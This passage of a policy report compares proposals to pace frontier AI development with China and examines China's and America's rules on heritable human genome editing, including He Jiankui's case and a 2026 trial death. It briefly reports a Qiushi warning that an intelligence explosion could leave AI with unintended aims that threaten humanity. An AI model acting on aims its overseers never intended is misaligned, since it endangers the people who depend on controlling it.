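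In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slowdown, in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

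Amodei also argued that democracies acting alone could slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects linked to the Communist Party, according to the summary of his essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He warned that if China pulled ahead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that Amodei treats one kind of lead as decisive and leaves out factories, energy and much else that makes a country powerful.

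Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the measured American lead in public models was between three and eight months in 2026. American companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lead longer. If they don't, most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that hold China back.

China might also slow down without an agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn from American ones, partly by training on the outputs of American models and partly by stealing methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. It suggests that the United States could begin with rules at home and extend them abroad later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a rule. Companies would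 disclose how they use their chips, an auditor would check the figures, and a cap would shift computing from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an AI-driven surge in AI progress by a year. Governments could use that year to put a more durable system in place, and the paper names MIRI's international agreement as one candidate.

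Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He welcomed the American and Chinese decision to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and wanted the United States to seek wider coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backed three bills to tighten chip controls and argued that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

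Amodei's proposal seems to offer China little beyond a safer world. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. He would have Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat gives China a reason to sign only if signing stops the throttling, but Amodei would keep the controls in place during the coordination.

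### The case from China

Chinese advocates of an agreement ask for less than MIRI does and put more weight on equal treatment. In February 2026, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. In May, shortly before Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and race to the top on safety. A newsletter on AI safety in China collected these remarks and several expert essays in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). The experts were not stating official policy, but such essays help shape debate in China.

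Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic". Xiao proposed cooperation on narrow, shared problems, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, rehearsing responses to accidents, and telling each other about incidents. One reason is that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to add detail to the two countries' 2024 understanding that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, and to bring in other nuclear powers.

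Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the most direct argument for mutual limits. Cai argued that the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become, unless they share some guardrails. Cai's conditions were that exchanges of safety information go both ways and that China not be "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. Cai also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange, and wanted developing countries to have a voice.

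These conditions clash with much of what Americans have proposed. Bessent's plan to start from American practices and spread them worldwide is close to what Cai rejects, and so are export controls on chips for civilian AI. A two-member council would be hard to reconcile with a voice for developing countries. But on that point the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank in Beijing, was nearer to MIRI, arguing in an essay that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world towards an effective system.

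None of these Chinese proposals would cap the capability of AI models. Most are confidence-building measures, which would require China to give up little while it is trying to catch up. The proposals are good evidence that influential people in China want to talk about AI risks, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a halt.

### When to negotiate

Metzl, MIRI and the employees' July letter all assume that limits are easiest to accept before either side has much to give up. Later, companies have products to protect, armed forces rely on the technology, and the side that is ahead can see what it would lose. Bargaining theorists make a formal version of this argument, in which a deal becomes harder once power starts to shift.

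Scher and colleagues add reasons specific to AI. Developers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Before anyone trains such a model, inspectors need only watch for large training runs. Afterwards they would also have to control how people run it, which would be far more intrusive. With each year of delay, there are also more chips to track, and governments have more reason to build secret data centres.

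Part of that opportunity may already be gone. The draft was meant to stop progress before AI could automate much of AI research, and Amodei wrote ten months later that this automation had begun. A treaty with the same aim would now probably need stricter controls than those in the 2025 text.

Negotiations can also start too early. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Metzl called a genetic treaty premature in 2008 for a similar reason. The cloning talks produced no binding ban even on cloning babies, which both camps opposed, because they could not agree about cloning for research. Governments accept a limit more easily when they have little to lose, but they must still agree on what to forbid and care enough to forbid it. They would give up little by limiting genetic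 enhancement today, because nobody can yet offer enhancement that reliably works, but for the same reason few leaders feel any need for an agreement.

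## The case that the race picture misdescribes China

Some writers doubt that China wants roughly what the United States wants, which supporters of staying ahead and supporters of early limits both assume. They argue that the two governments have different aims for AI, and that China already restricts embryo editing for its own reasons. If they are right, Americans don't need to stay ahead of a Chinese programme or negotiate a grand treaty to contain one.

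### What Beijing wants from AI

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reported on a Tokyo meeting co-hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. An AI expert from a leading Chinese university described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to build products with immediate uses, such as factory robots. The expert said that some people in China were interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that it was not driving Communist Party policy or most investment. The Party sees AI as one of many tools for governing, and worries about the disruption it could cause. This is one unnamed expert's account, and Kulacki concedes that the biggest Chinese companies are also pursuing AGI.

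Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the "AI+" initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The article also says the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which spread through the economy without giving one country permanent dominance.

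The gap in spending is also large. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But China may be spending less mainly because it can't afford more. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If that is the reason, their strategy could change once they have more of both. Some Chinese scientists do reject the American approach on principle. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, supports pursuing AGI but doubts that ever-larger language models will produce it, and thinks it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

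Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, goes furthest in rejecting the race picture. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argued that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and to a significant degree remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that the stronger versions of the story came almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has loosened its controls on advanced chips several times, which would be unexpected if it were in a race with China.

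Most of this evidence comes from Chinese officials' public statements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that scholars must infer Beijing's intentions from such statements and from rule changes, because its internal debates are closed. The absence of centralised compute is better evidence, since very large data centres are hard to hide.

### What Chinese leaders and companies said in 2026

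Xi Jinping's main speech on AI in 2026 fits the argument well. He told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and stay "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He talked about smart manufacturing and household devices, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system.

Official use of the phrase "super intelligence" since then reveals little about China's aims. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September to use it as a name for AI in general. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that Trump had adopted the term and Beijing went along with it.

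Chinese companies fit the argument less well. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that Alibaba's public embrace of superintelligence that year challenged the idea that China cares only about applications. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who collected these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), suspects that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

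That month *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with aims people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The article did not call for a slowdown and may express only the journal's own view. It suggests that some people near the top of the Party take superhuman AI seriously, but it is hardly evidence that China has a programme to build it.

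A speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast from a Washington think tank, said that people in both the United States and China see a race. The speaker thought Americans used the idea more to advance other goals, while in China it was "more baked into the dynamic". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race is almost entirely an American story.

The evidence from 2026 supports a more limited claim than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. There is no public sign of a Chinese state project to build superintelligence, but several large Chinese companies want AGI and some hope to automate AI research. Private companies also lead the work in the United States, where Trump's advisers have been divided. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. In ChinaFile's *Are There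 Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a set of expert comments from June 2026, one contributor argued that the most genuine racing between the two countries is over military uses, most of which do not yet exist.

### China's own limits on embryo editing

In genetics, the argument starts from rules that China already has. Joy Zhang, director of a research centre on global science at the University of Kent, counted the 2024 national guidelines as at least the fourth version of China's ban on reproductive genome editing in recent years (*China's ethics guidelines*, BioNews, August 2024). No treaty required any of these versions. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, reports that health officials began revising the ethics rules within a couple of months of He Jiankui's 2018 announcement of the first edited babies.

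Zhang questions whether the rules work. The 2024 guidelines require special ethics training for researchers, but don't make clear what it should contain or who is qualified to give it. In Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'* (2023), she warned that privately funded researchers could bypass rules that bound publicly funded ones. According to another Hastings Center account, in about 2022 only top-ranked hospitals could run high-risk trials, but those who broke the rules on such trials faced only administrative penalties, such as fines or the loss of a licence. A scientist or hospital hoping for a medical first might have thought those penalties worth risking.

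Patients have their own reasons to take part. Zhang writes that families affected by HIV accepted the danger of He's experiment because they faced severe stigma and had little social support. Stricter laboratory supervision would not remove those pressures.

Foreign criticism can change Chinese rules. When a Shanghai scientist caused an international controversy in 2003 by creating human-rabbit embryos, the authorities quickly banned such research, which they had earlier approved. But foreign attention does less for everyday enforcement, and can hurt the people working on it. In February 2023 Zhang and her colleagues held an online meeting at which Chinese academics questioned He, who had left prison and was promoting a new gene therapy. Within 36 hours he stopped marketing it to patients online. A foreign news article then presented the meeting as He's publicity stunt, and Zhang says the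 authorities used the article to silence some of the Chinese participants.

### How the race could become real

The race could become real even if it began as a fiction. One country's officials or companies cite a rival's supposed programme to justify their own. The rival sees that new programme as a threat and speeds up its own work, which seems to confirm the original fear.

The American half of this process is well documented. According to Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the government for OpenAI in 2017, warning American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Against racing to AGI* describes AI companies using the same argument against copyright rules. These warnings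 could still be right, but people who profit from them have a reason to exaggerate.

The evidence from China is thinner. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Another ChinaFile contributor reports that all the Chinese laboratories began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the key to recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, some in China felt a new urgency to develop comparable offensive tools.

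In the last two cases, though, Chinese companies were responding to what American models could do. Gentler language from Washington would not have removed that reason to catch up. The self-fulfilling argument better explains why safety advocates lose political ground than why companies compete.

### Modest technical exchange

If there is no single race to stop, the two governments can start with problems they share. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. The experts would discuss how AI might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and how unreliable models might damage critical infrastructure. They would also compare methods for testing models before release and controlling them afterwards.

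MacCarthy and Schonander insist on "parallel" action, an idea they borrow from Sheehan, rather than negotiation. Each government adopts a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, whether or not the other does the same. Their example is the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. Both governments already favoured the policy, so they had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

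They would keep export controls and Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda. They also warn against pressing China to restrict its open-weight models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. Both delegations would need senior officials and experts. At the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical specialists and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade.

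Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes the two sides will agree on red lines for risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come eventually, after the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

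Their plan would be cheap and would require little trust, but it would restrain only governments that already wanted restraint. Keeping chips out of the plan may also be difficult. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the chip issue the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks.

Supporters of a treaty can also argue that if Beijing does not want superintelligence, it would lose little by promising not to build it. The detailed terms would be harder to agree on, because limits on chips and large training runs could also restrict the ordinary commercial AI that China does want.

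### If China changes its aims

The best reply to this position is that a government can change its aims faster than a rival can respond. The Trump administration had opposed restrictions on AI laboratories, but in 2026, within about two months of the Mythos announcement, it introduced voluntary checks before release and agreed to talks with China. Beijing could decide just as quickly to race for AGI, while a rival might need years to build new data centres or a system of inspections. China's applied work would make that change easier, because that work trains engineers and creates demand for chips that an AGI project could also use.

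China's position on embryo editing could change too. Zhai Xiaomei, a key author of the 2024 guidelines, said they were meant to "leave an opening" for future clinical research on germline editing. In *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*, Chen and Hongjiao Zhang report that most Chinese academics and members of the public are enthusiastic about genome editing within ethical limits. But edited children would take decades to grow up, so other countries would have far longer to respond than they would to advances in AI.

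Even in AI, China could not get the chips for a sprint just by deciding to start one. It has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and others would probably notice if it put much of that into one project. Because China's aims could change suddenly, it makes sense to watch for signs of a sprint and prepare for one. But that possibility does not show that a sprint has begun. Chinese planners have to consider the same possibility about the United States, which already has most of the chips.

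## Does China have a programme of heritable genome editing?

Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese state has a programme of heritable genome editing, but outsiders could easily miss one. A clinic, a few embryologists and some willing parents would be enough to start, with no need for a giant data centre. Suspicion rests on one scientist's experiment in 2018, studies of intelligence in people and monkeys, military interest in biology, and a claim by an American intelligence chief. China has laws against implanting edited embryos, although deaths in other gene-editing trials give reason to doubt how closely the authorities watch hospitals.

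### He Jiankui's experiment

In 2018 He Jiankui was a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR-Cas9 on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter immune cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls that autumn, and another had a child in 2019. According to He Jiankui's own data, one twin kept a working copy of the gene, so she could still catch the virus. In January 2026 he told The New York Times (2026) that all three children were healthy, but nobody has checked this independently.

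Accounts differ on who paid for He Jiankui's work. Biberman, in *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, a 2024 report for the Wilson Center, notes that He Jiankui at first claimed Chinese government funding in various documents. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that he had raised the money himself and deliberately avoided supervision. Officials had an obvious motive to say so. But even a government research grant would not show that the ministry that awarded it had approved a pregnancy. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, investigators also said that he forged the ethics approval, which he would hardly have needed to do if the state had backed him.

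Some American scientists knew about the project before the public did. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former supervisor, worked on it with him. He Jiankui also told Stephen Quake of Stanford and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about a pregnancy months before the announcement.

The first official reaction to the births was an article on the website of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which hailed them as a breakthrough on 26 November 2018. The website deleted the article as criticism grew, and on 29 November the science ministry took action against the people involved. Some people in the official media apparently thought edited babies would bring China credit. The quick reversal suggests that nobody had prepared them for the news, which would be odd if the state had planned the births.

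In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. No criminal law then mentioned gene editing, so prosecutors charged them with practising medicine illegally. Sixth Tone reports that many legal experts thought the court had stretched the law to make an example of them. The convictions don't rule out a secret programme, because a government running one might also jail a freelancer who drew attention to the field. But nothing published about the case suggests that the state ordered the work.

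### Studies of intelligence

BGI, a gene-sequencing company in Shenzhen, grew rapidly after 2010, helped by a $1.5 billion loan from a state bank. Around 2012 it began looking for genetic variants linked to intelligence. It planned to sequence the DNA of about 2,000 people with exceptionally high test scores, many of them American, and compare it with that of ordinary people. The American physicist Stephen Hsu and the British psychologist Robert Plomin took part. In 2013 the magazine *Vice* wrote that China was "engineering genius babies".

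The researchers read DNA and did not edit any embryos. If they had found strong results, parents could have used polygenic scores based on them to choose among embryos. But the project faded without delivering the promised list of variants, and its most widely used product was PLINK 1.9, a free program for analysing genetic data. In 2016 Plomin's group in London published a study of about 1,400 people of extremely high intelligence and found no single protein-altering variant reliably associated with the trait.

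The clearest commercial successor to BGI's project is Genomic Prediction, an American embryo-testing company that Hsu later co-founded. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, the company helped to pay for Columbia University's embryo-editing study in 2026.

In the 2019 monkey experiment that Drexel cites, Su Bing and colleagues at the Kunming Institute of Zoology created 11 rhesus monkeys with extra, human copies of MCPH1, a gene involved in brain growth. Only five lived long enough to take memory tests. They did somewhat better than ordinary monkeys, and their brains matured more slowly, as human brains do, but grew no larger. The team used a virus to carry the gene into the embryos, and because the virus does not insert the gene at a chosen place, the method was not genome editing.

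The study used so few animals that it is weak evidence even about MCPH1. It does show that Chinese institutions will permit primate research that many Western ethics committees would refuse. However, an American brain-imaging specialist co-authored it, and giving a monkey a human gene is very different from editing a child's genome.

### The army and biology

In 2021 Reuters reported that BGI had developed a prenatal test with the Chinese military and used it to gather genetic data on millions of women. Citing the same investigation, Biberman writes that the company worked with the army to improve "population quality" and to combat hearing loss and altitude sickness in soldiers. BGI denied ever giving the authorities data from the test for defence purposes.

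"Population quality" is a routine phrase in Chinese health policy, though it sounds sinister in English and the idea has a eugenic history. A 1994 law on the care of mothers and infants uses it to describe the aim of healthier births, which includes ordinary prenatal screening. The army could use research on altitude sickness to decide which recruits to post to Tibet, without changing anyone's genes. The reporting is good evidence that BGI has worked for the army. In 2022 the Pentagon listed BGI as a Chinese military company, and in 2023 the Commerce Department restricted trade with three of its subsidiaries, partly because genetic data might reach military programmes. Neither decision was based on any claim about edited embryos.

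The most dramatic allegation came from John Ratcliffe, then US Director of National Intelligence, who wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2020 that China had tested members of its army in the hope of creating "soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities". Ratcliffe presumably had access to secret reports, so the claim deserves some weight. But the US government has published no evidence for it, and China rejected the article. Ratcliffe did not say whether the tests involved genes, drugs or something else. The alleged tests were on serving soldiers, so any editing would have been somatic rather than heritable.

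Chinese officers have written openly about biology as a field of war. In *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019), Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick analysed some of this writing, including a 2016 doctoral dissertation from a military institution that listed CRISPR among three main technologies for improving soldiers' performance. The student's research concerned the other two, a drug that keeps people awake and magnetic stimulation of the brain. Kania and VornDick considered genetic enhancement of soldiers hypothetical but saw early signs of military interest.

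Most of the other writing of this kind that Biberman found concerns weapons. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, mentions "specific ethnic genetic attacks", which would mean germs or toxins aimed at people with particular genes. Many of China's CRISPR trials have taken place at the army's main hospital in Beijing, but that hospital also treats patients, so a trial there need not have a military purpose. The closest Biberman came to a "smoking gun" was an American witness's claim that a Wuhan laboratory had worked on the Nipah virus, which has nothing to do with human enhancement. The report concluded that the public data were too limited to establish Beijing's full intentions.

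The Chinese army's interest was partly a response to the United States. In 2015 the head of its medical research academy noted that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had opened a biotechnology office, and wrote that biotechnology was becoming a new "strategic commanding height". American officials now cite such remarks as a reason for concern about China.

An army would also have little use for heritable editing, because edited children take so long to grow up, whereas drugs, training and somatic treatments could help soldiers who are already serving. A government that wanted a more capable population might accept the wait, but the military evidence does not show that China's leaders are pursuing heritable editing for that purpose.

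### What Chinese law forbids

China's science and health ministries issued ethics guidelines in 2003 that forbade implanting edited embryos, but breaking them carried no specific criminal penalty. According to Sixth Tone, officials do not always apply ministry guidelines evenly, especially in regions such as Shenzhen that Beijing has given more freedom to pursue growth.

The legislature closed that gap with an amendment to the Criminal Law that took effect on 1 March 2021. A new part of Article 336 outlaws "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies". Offenders face a fine and up to three years in prison in serious cases, and a fine and three to seven years in especially serious ones. The text contains no exception for state or military hospitals. Scientists may still edit embryos for research, because the crime is implanting them.

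Article 1009 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, also sets a broader duty that medical research on human genes and embryos follow state rules and not "endanger human health" or violate ethics. The article has no penalty of its own, but a court could use it to decide whether a researcher had broken a legal duty.

The ethics guidelines of July 2024 are stricter than the criminal law in one respect, because they cover all clinical research. They call any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not allowed", as quoted in Xinhua's *China publishes ethical guidelines for human genome editing research* (2024). The ban begins with the word "currently", and it leaves the opening that Zhai Xiaomei described. Officials could consider trials later if researchers solved the safety problems, society broadly agreed and strict supervision were in place.

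These rules are fairly strong evidence against an open state programme, because a government preparing one would have little reason to make its central step a crime. They are much weaker evidence against a secret programme, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party and would not stop a project that its leaders had approved.

The law may be more useful against private clinics, but Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, doubts that it is easy to enforce even there. Investigators need specialist knowledge to gather evidence, and several agencies share oversight, which can leave gaps.

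### A death in Shanghai

In 2026, deaths in clinical trials drew scrutiny to China's supervision of its hospitals. The best-documented case involved a somatic treatment, so the ban on heritable editing did not apply. But it illustrates how much a leading hospital can approve, and then conceal, without the government stepping in.

A young girl had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development with no effective treatment. The Beijing science writer Jane Qiu (2026) describes her condition as mild in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*. In July 2023 the girl's family asked Qiu Zilong, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, to design a gene-editing therapy for her. On 24 March 2025 doctors at Xinhua Hospital injected her with trillions of viral particles carrying the editing tools. She died a week later of a clotting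 disorder in her small blood vessels, a complication of the therapy.

The Shanghai city government investigated the trial, and the state broadcaster published its findings in full on 13 November 2026 (央视新闻, *上海公布“交大医学院基因编辑研究事件”调查结果*). The hospital's ethics committee had asked for more safety data but approved the trial without receiving it. The laboratory team finished a safety study in monkeys in February 2025, before the injection, but did not tell the head of the clinical trial about the warning signs. The consent form mentioned severe complications without drawing attention to the risk of death.

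The family gave about 5.3 million yuan towards the research, and cash and gifts worth about 1.06 million yuan to members of the team, including 900,000 yuan to the first author of the resulting paper. *Nature* published it in February 2026. The paper mentioned neither the gifts nor the girl's death, though the inquiry found no fabricated data.

The authorities dismissed Qiu Zilong and the first author and barred both from government research projects for five years. They demoted or disciplined six other people. The inquiry's published decisions did not include criminal charges.

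After the first death, two more came to light in trials of therapies from the Chinese companies HuidaGene and RiboX. The HuidaGene death, also in a gene-editing trial, had gone undisclosed for about 15 months. Jane Qiu quotes the anonymous founder of a patients' organisation who had come across other unreported deaths but gave no number.

Local approval helps explain how this could happen. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) explains that doctors at major Chinese hospitals can test some new therapies after a review by their own institution, without permission from the national drug regulator. The system has made early research fast and cheap, but it leaves the decision to a hospital that may want the prestige of a medical first. New national regulations took effect in May 2026, limiting such trials to top-tier hospitals and raising the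 penalties. The Shanghai girl died before these regulations existed, so her case doesn't show whether they work.

The central government evidently does not follow every risky experiment in China's hospitals. Any given scandal is therefore less likely to reflect a state plan, but Chinese promises are also harder to rely on. Beijing could sincerely agree to prevent heritable editing and still fail to notice a private team until a child was born, as happened in 2018. In both that case and the Shanghai case, foreign publications broke the news before anyone was punished.

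Access to the American market could give Chinese hospitals a stronger incentive to report deaths. A US congressional committee put the Chinese share of new medicines licensed worldwide at 48% in 2025. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee wants the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop accepting early trial data from China. A blanket ban would remove the incentive to report deaths, because the FDA would reject a hospital's data even if it reported them honestly.

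### The American rule

The United States has no federal law that specifically makes it a crime to implant an edited embryo, and relies instead on a clause in the budget. A company must apply to the FDA before testing a new drug or biological product on people. Section 734 of the 2026 agriculture and FDA budget, in the text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), forbids the agency to acknowledge an application for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". Any such application legally counts as never received, so the trial cannot begin. A clinic that went ahead anyway would probably violate federal drug law.

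Representative Robert Aderholt introduced the clause in 2015, and Congress has to renew it with each budget. Scientists who wanted to drop it in 2019 argued that the FDA should review embryo editing like any other new therapy, according to Scientific American. The current version became law on 12 November 2025 in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025). The House has passed the same wording for 2027, but Congress has not yet agreed on that budget, so the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Such laws normally keep the previous year's conditions.

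| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Implanting an edited embryo | A crime in serious cases, with up to seven years in prison | No specific federal crime, but the FDA cannot authorise a trial |
| Editing embryos in the laboratory | Legal, under ethics guidelines | Legal under federal law, but usually without federal money |
| How long the ban on clinical use lasts | Until the legislature changes the Criminal Law | Until the budget law expires, unless Congress renews it |

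On paper, China's ban is tougher and more permanent than America's. In practice, the FDA closely controls American drug trials, while Chinese hospitals have approved many of their own. It is hard to say which country would be more likely to catch a private team in time.

### American and British embryo experiments

In 2020, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR-Cas9 to try to repair EYS, a gene in which mutations cause blindness. The repair failed in about half the embryos, and some lost a whole chromosome. The laboratory then turned to base editing for a study that *Nature* published in September 2026. The researchers changed PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and the HBG genes, which help to make the fetal form of haemoglobin. In some embryos they changed both targets at once.

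The base-edited embryos had none of this damage and few small errors. Embryos developed when the team injected the editor as a finished protein, but stopped growing when it supplied RNA instructions for making the editor.

Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, with the change in only some of their cells. In a child, the unedited cells might stop the treatment from working or cause medical problems. The researchers think they could prevent mosaicism by editing earlier, between five and twelve hours after fertilisation. Štěpán Jeřábek, the first author, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the aim was to understand how embryos repair DNA, and that many safety questions remain.

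In June, Kathy Niakan and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published a different kind of base-editing study in *Nature*, one not intended to correct a disease. They switched off a gene called NANOG in human embryos and found that the embryos could no longer form the cells that become the body. Britain's fertility regulator had licensed the work, and the researchers let the embryos die within six and a half days of fertilisation.

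Scientists in China have used base editing on human embryos since 2017, at least once with a collaborator in the United States. They did not use the embryos for pregnancies either. All three countries therefore have people with some of the skills a heritable editing programme would need, but laboratory work of this kind does not show whether a country intends to edit children.

Stated commercial plans are better evidence of intent, and the best-known ones are American. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised about $30 million to work on embryo editing from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI. The company had considered working in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the rules might be looser. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, said it would start with research and go further only if the method proved safe.

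Origin Genomics, a New York company, aims to correct mutations that cause severe inherited diseases, and promises to operate only in the United States. Its launch announcement describes it as "solely focused on research", but *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that it also hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its founder, Cathy Tie, had earlier launched Manhattan Genomics. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, that company and another American embryo-editing company have already closed because of money problems and internal conflict.

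Egli's next experiments will have money from Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening and predicts traits including intelligence. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company hoped eventually to bring such technologies into clinics as part of a "Genetic Optimization" service. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the research would give "baby improvers" a manual. He thinks most parents who want to avoid an inherited disease would do better to screen their embryos.

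A suspicious official in Beijing could build a case against the United States by citing better embryo editing than China has reported, wealthy backers, companies that advertise genetic improvement, and a legal barrier that Congress could let lapse in any budget. The official would still have no evidence of an American state programme, just as Americans who suspect China have no evidence of a Chinese one.

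### What would count as evidence

Public evidence indicates that a Chinese scientist illegally produced three gene-edited children and that Chinese laboratories edit embryos without implanting them. The claim about enhanced soldiers remains unproven, and proving it would not settle whether China was altering future generations.

The strongest evidence of a state programme would be an official order, budget or contract for editing embryos that doctors meant to implant. An exception to Article 336, or a decision by regulators that the conditions in the 2024 guidelines had been met, would also be evidence. Beijing could make either change openly and for medical reasons. Permission to prevent a fatal childhood disease would not amount to an enhancement programme, so outsiders would need to look at which genes doctors were allowed to edit.

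A secret project would leave less obvious evidence. Leading embryo-editing specialists might stop publishing and move to military institutes. State clinics might recruit healthy couples who had no medical reason for IVF, then follow their children for years with genetic and psychological tests. Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but several together would be hard to dismiss. Testimony from parents or staff would be stronger evidence.

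The absence of such signs is mildly reassuring. The Soviet Union hid much of its germ-weapons programme for years, and a pilot project with a few dozen families would be easier to hide. But a programme large enough to change a country's population would be much harder to hide, because it would need thousands of mothers, doctors and children and have to continue for decades.

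## How large an advantage each technology could give, and how soon

A government deciding whether to accept a limit needs some idea of what it would give up. In human genetics, it can estimate much of this with a short calculation. Discussion of a genetic race tends to focus on intelligence, which clinics can already try to raise by using polygenic scores to select embryos.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

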